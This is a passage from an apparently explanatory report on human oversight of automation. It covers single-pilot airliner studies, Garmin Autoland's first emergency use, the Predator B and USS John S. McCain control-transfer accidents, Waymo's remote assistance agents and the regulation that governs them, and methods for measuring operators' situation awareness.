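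| | Two pilots | One resting, then recalled | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average workload of the pilot flying (0 to 100) | 47 | 42 | 67 |
| Average safety rating (1 is completely acceptable, 7 completely unacceptable) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Everyone landed safely. The difference in workload could be due to chance, and the safety ratings are the opinions of pilots, who have a stake in the answer. The lone pilots' omissions are harder to dismiss. One never opened a checklist, and none of the three who lost cabin pressure put on an oxygen mask.

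In another scenario both generators failed, which also disabled the autopilot. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, report that crews with a resting captain started the checklist almost four minutes later than normal pairs. One pilot flying alone never extended the flaps and landed at 200 knots, compared with a reference speed of about 140 with flaps. He ran off the side of the runway and steered back on. A crew with a recalled captain also left the runway, after landing harder than the aircraft's design allows. Normal pairs struggled too, and no crew managed the cabin pressure properly.

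These were ordinary 737 cockpits, with nothing added to make up for the missing pilot. The results therefore give some idea of how much a second pilot contributes today, but they can't rule out that a cockpit designed for one pilot would work.

### Waking the captain

After manufacturers approached EASA about reduced crews, the agency commissioned its own study. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, and Germany's aerospace centre ran the simulators. The main question was whether eMCO could be as safe as normal flights, on which a pilot is alone only while the other takes a short break. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments.

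Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew on alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine lone pilots recalled the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less work later, but almost all the pilots said it was awkward to wake a colleague, especially a captain, for nothing.

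One of the five who waited set course for Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. He realised his mistake when the two pilots went over the decision together. In another crew, the captain initially chose Lisbon after he had returned, so people flying with a colleague can make the same error. Both crews eventually went elsewhere.

In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload at least 8 out of 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm. Several pilots said the A350's automation made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

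People think less clearly for a while after waking. This is called sleep inertia, and it can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure in the experiment therefore told returning captains to touch nothing and take no part in decisions for 15 minutes. Five of the nine did not fully comply in the medical scenario, and six did not in the hydraulic one. They had spent the break in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they did not have sleep inertia. But a captain who has just woken may be no more willing to sit and watch an emergency, and Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

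Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, tested pilots who had actually slept. Five crews came to an A320 simulator at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. The first officers then slept in their cockpit seats while electrodes on their faces recorded their sleep. Three crews had the rest period cut short after 67 minutes by news of a closed airport, and faced a simulated engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full rest period of two and a half hours and faced the same fire 40 minutes after it ended.

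Crews with a pilot who had just woken took 1.0 minute on average to press the engine's fire button, and the other crews took 0.9 minutes. The small difference is reassuring, but one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, and his captain did both jobs. Another captain said he had slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up.

The pilots left flying alone may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. They could not have coffee or food, and there was no comparison flight with both pilots awake, so the early start may explain much of their tiredness. Fischer and her colleagues had planned for ten crews but struggled to recruit them, and they drew no statistical conclusions from the five that took part.

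### Ninety seconds to notice

If the lone pilot collapses, a person or a monitoring system has to detect it. In a 1971 simulation that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with individual times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen want any monitoring system to do about as well.

A camera can check a lone pilot for signs of impairment by measuring how far their eyelids have closed, much as some cars monitor their drivers. The aircraft could also prompt the pilot to respond from time to time, like the "dead man's" devices on trains. But a colleague can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask a question, and researchers found no single instrument that detects every kind of impairment. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they may discover a problem too late, and cargo flights have no cabin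 crew.

Estimates of how often pilots are incapacitated depend on what counts as incapacitation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. In the project's survey, the 4,161 pilots who gave information on incapacitation or impairment had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average, which is more than 40,000 times as often. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary exhaustion, but eMCO would still have to deal with an exhausted pilot flying alone.

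US accident data from the 1980s include 51 pilot incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. In charter and similar flying there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Accident files may overrepresent charter cases that ended in a crash, but there is little doubt that having no second pilot to take over makes incapacitation more deadly.

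A healthy pilot uses the toilet about every two hours, but a pilot flying alone would have to stay belted in for up to two and a half hours. If the cabin lost pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

### The verdict and the reaction

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They named incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking as the main problems, and found no technology or procedure that could make up for the last. They did not conclude that eMCO is dangerous. They could not assess the systems manufacturers plan to install, because manufacturers had not shared the details.

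Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that a single-pilot airliner has to be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and landing there, because its only pilot may collapse. The pilot would then mostly watch and step in for whatever the designers had not foreseen, the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983. An operator on the ground could help. Johnson (2015), in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, reports a simulation in which ground operators were able to assist a flight they had joined with little knowledge of its situation. That arrangement needs a secure and reliable radio link, though, and assigning a ground operator to every flight from start to finish would eliminate the salary savings.

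EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology, including monitoring of pilots' alertness, is useful on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. In *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, Dubois saw a change in EASA's position, although the agency called the outcome "aligned with expectations". AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) described a temporary pause and expected Airbus to continue its research. Pilots' representatives welcomed the study as validation but said it was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

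### How Garmin Autoland works

Some small aircraft already have software that can land without a pilot. Garmin, an American avionics maker, introduced Autoland in 2019, mainly for aircraft whose passengers would otherwise be helpless if the pilot collapsed. An activation goes through these steps:

1. Someone on board presses a button, or the system starts by itself when it determines that the pilot can no longer fly. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025) gives hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, as an example. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found it unclear how such a system makes that judgment.
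2. The software chooses an airport and runway, taking account of distance, weather, terrain, fuel and runway length.
3. It steers, sets the engine power, descends, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.
4. Meanwhile an automated voice tells air traffic control about the emergency and the expected landing time, and the cockpit displays tell passengers what is happening.
5. A pilot can cancel all this at any point by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel.

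### Colorado, December 20, 2025

The first emergency use of Autoland was in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200, built in 1984 and fitted with the system ten months earlier, according to King Air Magazine. The plane left Aspen at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure, at about 23,000 feet according to Particle.news' *Colorado King Air Uses Garmin Autoland to Complete First Real-World Emergency Landing*. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there at 2:19 p.m.

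Early reports, such as Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, described an incapacitated pilot, possibly because Autoland's radio calls had announced one. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* adds that after some initial confusion the pilots chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex.

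This account comes from the operator, which has an interest in presenting its crew as capable. In its first statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system "was activated", but did not mention anyone's health. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to do without a pressurized cabin, which supports the operator's account of the fault. The pilots were probably fit to fly, but the public evidence for that is still mostly their employer's account.

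If so, Autoland misjudged their condition. The exact trigger is uncertain because Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* mentions both loss of pressure and loss of communication. Neither is direct evidence that a pilot has passed out. Low cabin pressure is a good reason to suspect it, but a much weaker one if the pilot is wearing an oxygen mask.

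The software selected the destination, flew the aircraft and made the radio calls, but the pilots seem to have kept effective control. They knew that Autoland was flying and could have stopped it by pressing a button. They chose to leave it engaged, which was probably sensible for two people in masks with an unexplained fault. The controllers wrongly believed that the pilot was incapacitated, because they had heard an automated message to that effect.

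### When the software judges the pilot

An airliner with one pilot awake and an aircraft with Autoland both need software that takes control when it classifies the pilot as unable to fly. The software can err either by taking over from a healthy pilot or by leaving an unconscious one in charge.

The first mistake is hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every real case but raises a false alarm once in 10,000 flight hours. At the medical rate above, it would raise about 2,200 false alarms for each real emergency. If it also had to catch the subtle cases that pilots reported in the survey, real cases would outnumber false alarms by 20 to 1. But the right response to a drowsy pilot is to sound an alarm or wake the colleague, not to take over the aircraft.

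The Colorado flight suggests that a false takeover can do little harm if a healthy pilot can cancel it. But an impaired pilot can cancel it too, and people short of oxygen often feel fine while making terrible decisions. Zon and Roelen want eMCO aircraft to prevent an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls, but software that can do this could also lock out a healthy pilot by mistake. Pilots faced a similar problem with MCAS, when they had to fight software that was acting on a false reading.

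A pilot may also be fit but malicious. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Current autoland would not have stopped him, because he could have cancelled it. With two pilots in the cockpit, each can judge whether the other is fit to fly, and I know of no proposed sensor that does this as well.

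The choice is even harder when there is little time. During cruise, the software can prompt the pilot and wait a minute for a response, as some cars do before they stop themselves. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck want detection to be almost instantaneous during takeoff and landing. The software would then have to decide on very little evidence, when a healthy pilot would have the least time to cancel a mistake.

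## Control from workstations: a drone, a warship and driverless taxis

A single-pilot airliner might one day rely on an operator on the ground. Drone pilots already work on the ground, and the helmsmen of some warships and the staff who support driverless taxis also command their vehicles through screens. Control can move between workstations, or between a workstation and the vehicle's software, and people can lose track of who or what is in control.

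### Nogales: the same lever on two consoles

On the night of April 25, 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) when its engine stopped. It glided into a hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, and hurt nobody. The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, and sat in a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista.

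The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second, so both had the same levers. What a lever did depended on which console was flying the aircraft. One of them, the condition lever, worked like this:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
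|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle position, which locked the iris. If nobody moved it before a transfer, the same position would cut off the fuel.

The checklist covered this. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reproduces its steps: turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", then match the condition, speed and power levers to those on the other console. The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back.

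That night the first console's lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The pilot did not take out the checklist, and later said he had been in a hurry. He checked the first two items, the stability system and the ignition, but not the third, the condition lever.

He transferred control at 3:32:57. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen of the second console, among several other warnings in no order of urgency. He noticed only that the aircraft was losing height. The console's main display showed no engine data, because camera operators did not need it. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

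The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen as well. He and the technician then cut the radio link, because a Predator that loses contact is programmed to climb to a set altitude and fly a fixed route until the link returns. This would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen, but the second was working, and without an engine the aircraft could not climb. It had also switched off its satellite link to save battery power, so nobody could reach it once it sank below the ground antenna's horizon.

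NTSB investigators thought the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes before the link went dead, the right lever was in front of him, and the aircraft would have responded to it. As at San Francisco, he lacked only the knowledge of what was wrong. His mode confusion was hard to detect by looking at his hands or the lever, because neither had moved. But an instructor who came in just after the technician cut the link saw at once from the console that the controls were in the wrong positions.

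CBP had verbally approved this pilot on condition that an instructor was in the station. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot had to phone him. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match. His training record showed that he had not completed the exercise on handing over control in flight.

The NTSB named the unused checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause, and listed the unresolved console failures among the contributing factors. Its formal finding doesn't mention the lever, but its letter to CBP starts with it. Starting with the lever is better, because the station's log recorded 16 lockups in the four and a half months before the crash, so pilots were going to need the checklist regularly and under stress, and skipping one line was enough to stop the engine. The engine of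 a very similar aircraft had already stopped in 2004 after a Coast Guard crew switched positions, but the crew restarted it.

A change proposed after the crash would block a transfer while the levers' positions did not match. Eighteen months later, the NTSB still had not received the details it needed to judge whether the change worked. Even if it did, it would apply only at the moment of transfer. The U.S. Air Force found that the operator of another Predator B, lost in the Seychelles in 2012, had shut down the engine by moving the condition lever to a position that closed the fuel valve.

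### USS John S. McCain: steering from the next seat

The Nogales pilot thought a working console had failed. On the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, the helmsman's console had stopped steering the ship, but only because steering control had passed to the sailor beside him.

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the *McCain* was heading for Singapore at about 18 knots through one of the world's busiest straits, overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC*. The helmsman was controlling both course and speed from touch screens. At 5:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to do both and ordered the crew to split the work, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The helmsman would keep steering, and a second sailor at the neighbouring lee helm station would take the throttles.

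While trying to transfer control of the throttles to the lee helm, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter a current. The rudder now returned to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. He turned his wheel, but nothing happened, and at about 5:21 he reported that he had lost steering.

The transfer had also unlinked, or "un-ganged", the throttles, so one adjustment no longer changed the speed of both propeller shafts. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The Navy's 2017 investigation found that the right shaft kept turning at the higher speed for another 68 seconds, which pushed the bow further left, towards the tanker. Sailors in after steering, a compartment near the rudders, then took over the steering but briefly turned the rudder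 to the left as well.

The ships collided at 5:24. The tanker's bow tore a 28-foot hole in the destroyer and flooded a compartment where sailors were asleep. Ten died and 48 were injured. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the *McCain* could have avoided the tanker until about half a minute before the collision, and that some people on watch did not know it was coming.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a summary of its 2019 report, says steering was available at all times. The accidental transfer of steering was possible because the crew was using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard. In that mode, Professional Mariner explains, one station could take over steering unilaterally.

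The NTSB criticized the interface, the written procedures and the training. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, it concluded that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" and that the bridge's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. Those procedures would not have helped the sailors, unlike the good checklist that the Predator pilot never opened. Some of the sailors had recently come from a cruiser with a different steering system, much as the Predator pilot had come from an aircraft without the troublesome lever. Several were also severely tired.

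This time the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, rather than the operators' actions. The Navy also held the captain responsible, and he pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018. His order was reasonable in itself, since the helmsman had too much to do. But it changed the layout of the controls in heavy traffic, which the NTSB thought raised the risk of an accident.

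In 2019 the Navy announced it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones from the summer of 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that crews had told a Navy survey they preferred physical throttles. These would have helped with the unlinked throttles, because a sailor can see and feel that one lever is forward and the other back. They would have helped less with the first mistake, because the helmsman can't tell from a throttle lever that the steering is now at the next seat.

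### What a remote worker can tell a driverless taxi

Operators commanded the Predator and the *McCain* continuously. A Waymo taxi is driven by software, with no human driver on board or elsewhere. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who reviews the situation and answers.

Most of what the public knows about these workers came out in 2026. On February 3, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on February 4 that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The replies to Markey, including those from Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and the driverless-truck operator Aurora (2026), show that the companies give their staff different powers.

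| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

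Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. In every other case its software can reject the agent's suggestions. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

The agent therefore cannot overrule the software. Agents also do not watch the cars between requests. They usually answer within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for a question from another car. They are normally out of the loop, and Waymo argues that this is safe because the car never depends on them to avoid a collision.

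Remote agents still matter after a collision. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the line between advising and driving. He argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for the tens of seconds when it is requesting help. That stretches the SAE definitions, because Level 2 requires constant supervision and a Waymo agent has no means of providing it. But Koopman is right that calling an agent's answer "advice" does not determine how much it can change what the car does.

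### One wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB counted six vehicles in all that passed the bus during the stop.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) uses this case to challenge the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism holds when the software asks an agent what something means because it cannot interpret it confidently. The right to reject advice offers the least protection then, since the software has little information of its own to check the answer against. If an agent instead suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist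 and the software can refuse.

Markey's report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at delayed images, but neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents with foreign licences are the half who work in the Philippines. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 7 feet in 150 milliseconds and 11 feet in 250. That would matter a lot for steering remotely, but much less for deciding whether a stopped bus has its lights on.

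Agents cannot protect against an error that the software does not notice, because the software sends them no request. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the cars requested help, but there would have been no reason for a request if the software mistook the closed lane for an open one.

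### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent per 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* cites this as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts the ratio with the one operator per three cars that Chinese regulators long required.

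The ratio rules out remote driving, but it is weaker evidence of how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour covers about 340 miles. If a request took 20 seconds and the agents were busy half the time, they could answer one for every four miles of driving. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo says that its software resolves most requests before an agent replies. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

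Requests to agents can also surge above the average. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may not have been able to ask.

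Suppose again that each request takes 20 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. If 300 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 900 ahead of it and waits more than four minutes. The real figures are not public, but any service staffed for normal days will build up a queue like this once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Here, the power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at the same time.

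According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March 2026 city hearing, over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Axios gives the city's whole Waymo fleet as about 1,000, so the figure probably counts stalls, with some cars stopping more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. In one case the city waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond.

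Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is hard to maintain, because the software generated more requests for confirmation than the staff could handle. Waymo's remedy also treated the stalls as a software problem. The company sent its cars an update with more information about regional power cuts so that they can act more decisively at dark signals, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It also promised better training for the people who answer its emergency hotline. Giving the software more authority should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes a check that Waymo had considered worthwhile. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During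 Crises* (2025).

### How anyone could tell who had control

| Case | Where control was | What people nearby believed | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales | The second console | Neither console worked | A main display without engine data, and one tone for all faults |
| *John S. McCain* | Steering at the lee helm | The steering had failed | Touch screens that the crew misread |
| San Francisco | The car's software, waiting for an answer | Firefighters could not know when a car would move | A hotline with its own backlog |

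The drone and warship crews both mistook a transfer of control for a breakdown. The two feel the same to an operator because the controls stop having their usual effect. Both crews then responded to the wrong problem, which made matters worse.

A safer transfer requires both sides to take part. Airline pilots do this by voice, with one saying "you have control" and the other confirming it. The *McCain*'s steering system had an electronic safeguard in its normal mode, and the change proposed for the Predator would have compared the two consoles' levers. But operators most need to transfer control when one station has failed and can't confirm anything. That is a good reason to have a backup mode in which one station can take over alone, but not to use that mode in ordinary traffic. The Predator's software could have compared the new console's lever with the last command the aircraft had received,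 which would have worked even if the old console was frozen.

Waymo's staff avoid this confusion because the software always drives. But people on the street, such as firefighters, cannot see whether a stopped taxi is about to move, is waiting for an agent or has lost its connection, and there is nobody in the driver's seat to ask.

### What the law asks of remote operators

California's newest rules deal mostly with that problem. The state has allowed driverless testing and deployment since 2018. Its original rules required companies testing driverless cars to monitor them over a communication link and to train their remote operators, who needed a suitable driving licence. The California DMV announced a thorough revision on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must now answer calls from police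 and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the cars must let remote staff talk with officials at the scene, according to Particle News' *California lets police cite AV manufacturers for driverless car violations*. Responders must be able to override the car manually. If officials declare an emergency area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The 30-second deadline is a great improvement on an hour, but it applies only to answering the call, so a company could meet it while its car still blocks the street. The manual override may be more useful to a fire crew, though San Francisco officials object to having their crews move the cars at all.

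German law describes the job in more detail. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off its automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down truck, it must propose the manoeuvre and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve it, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. The supervisor must also respond to the vehicle's warnings about its condition, and contact the passengers without delay if it has stopped itself for safety. As at Waymo, nobody has to watch continuously, but the law makes a human responsible for the decision. A separate ordinance, in force for a trial period since December 2025, covers remote driving and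 treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that travels with nobody responsible for driving it needs a licensed operator. This company has general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. A separate company, usually the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties, including any on staffing, to later regulations. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

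The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced a bill that would set requirements for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable. The bill would also require companies to report on how they use remote staff.

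## Experiments on whether supervisors know what the automation is doing

The Predator pilot, the *McCain*'s helmsman and the Asiana crew all had working controls, but misunderstood what their software was doing. Investigators worked this out afterwards from recordings and interviews, whereas researchers using a simulator can pause the simulation and ask operators what they think the software is doing.

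### Freezing the simulator

Mica Endsley, whose three levels of situation awareness most researchers use, introduced this method in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a version of it with 31 people in a simplified aircraft simulator. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) The participants watched dials and warning lights, answered radio calls, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks within limits, and steered by hand whenever the autopilot failed. The method works like this:

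1. The researchers list the operator's goals and the information each one requires, and turn the list into a bank of questions. Smith and colleagues wrote 91.
2. The operator works until the simulator stops without warning. Here it stopped 12 times in 24 minutes, at random intervals.
3. The displays go blank, so the operator has to answer from memory.
4. The operator answers a random selection of questions, in this case six yes-or-no questions at each level of awareness.
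5. The researchers check the answers against the simulator's record, and the task resumes.

| Level | Sample question | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is pump 3 on? | The pump's current state |
| Comprehension | Is the fuel in tank A rising? | Which pumps feed and drain the tank, and their combined effect |
| Projection | Will the autopilot fail within 15 seconds? | What makes it disengage, and whether that is about to happen |

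Smith and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by giving one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, then subtracting the share of all participants who had answered that question correctly. If 80 percent got it right, a correct answer scored 0.2 and a wrong one scored −0.8. Someone guessing would get three of the six questions right on average, and the participants averaged 4.87, so it was hard to tell a well-informed operator from a lucky one. The researchers therefore averaged each score with the ones before and after it.

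SAGAT's great strength is that it checks answers against facts. But it requires freezing the task and blanking the displays, which can't be done to a real car on a motorway and makes the questions partly a test of memory. A pilot who has forgotten the fuel level but knows where to find it may be in good control. An alternative method, SPAM, leaves the displays on and times the answers. The questions also teach people what to watch, and Smith and colleagues paid for correct answers, an incentive that ordinary drivers lack.

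### Ratings, eye movements and brain signals

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves afterwards. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, describe it as ten items on a seven-point scale, which cover the demand on the operator's attention, the supply of attention and the operator's understanding. The usual formula is

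awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

On the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), an operator whose ratings total 15 for understanding, 12 for demand on attention and 20 for supply of attention scores 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. SART is quick and can be used on real roads, but people can't rate what they failed to notice. The Asiana trainee could have rated his awareness highly while his speed was falling, because he believed the autothrottle was holding it.

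Eye tracking records where operators look, how often and for how long, without relying on their opinions. But airline pilots have sometimes looked directly at a new mode on the display and not understood what it meant, so a glance is better evidence of perception than of comprehension.

Smith and colleagues wanted to estimate awareness without interrupting participants. Six sensors recorded the participants' eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and brain activity (using both EEG and infrared light) while they worked. The researchers then built models to predict freeze-probe scores from these signals and tested the models on held-back trials. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

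| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensors in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| A model for each sensor, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye-tracking and EEG models, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| One model trained on shuffled scores | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

The signals clearly contain some information about awareness, but the typical error was still about 0.6 standard deviations. The figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Averaging made neighbouring scores share some of the same answers, and each model had been trained on other trials from the people it was tested on. The comparison with shuffled scores can't rule out either advantage, because shuffling removes both. A system in a car would have to work on drivers who weren't in its training data, and preferably without an EEG cap.

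Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scores to remove differences between parts of the task, so even a perfect prediction would show only that an operator was losing track, not whether he had missed a fuel pump or the autopilot.

### Awareness under increasing automation

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the classic experiment on losing awareness through automation. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The experiment compared five levels of automation. At the first level, participants decided alone. At the second, the system advised them. At the third, it acted if they agreed, at the fourth, it acted unless they objected, and at the fifth, it decided everything. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide without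 it.

Awareness was lower under automation, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants still perceived the basic facts about as well as before, but they understood less well what those facts meant for their route. Leaving people some part in the decisions reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. This differs from the failing vigilance that worried Bainbridge, because a supervisor can keep watching and still stop thinking the situation through.

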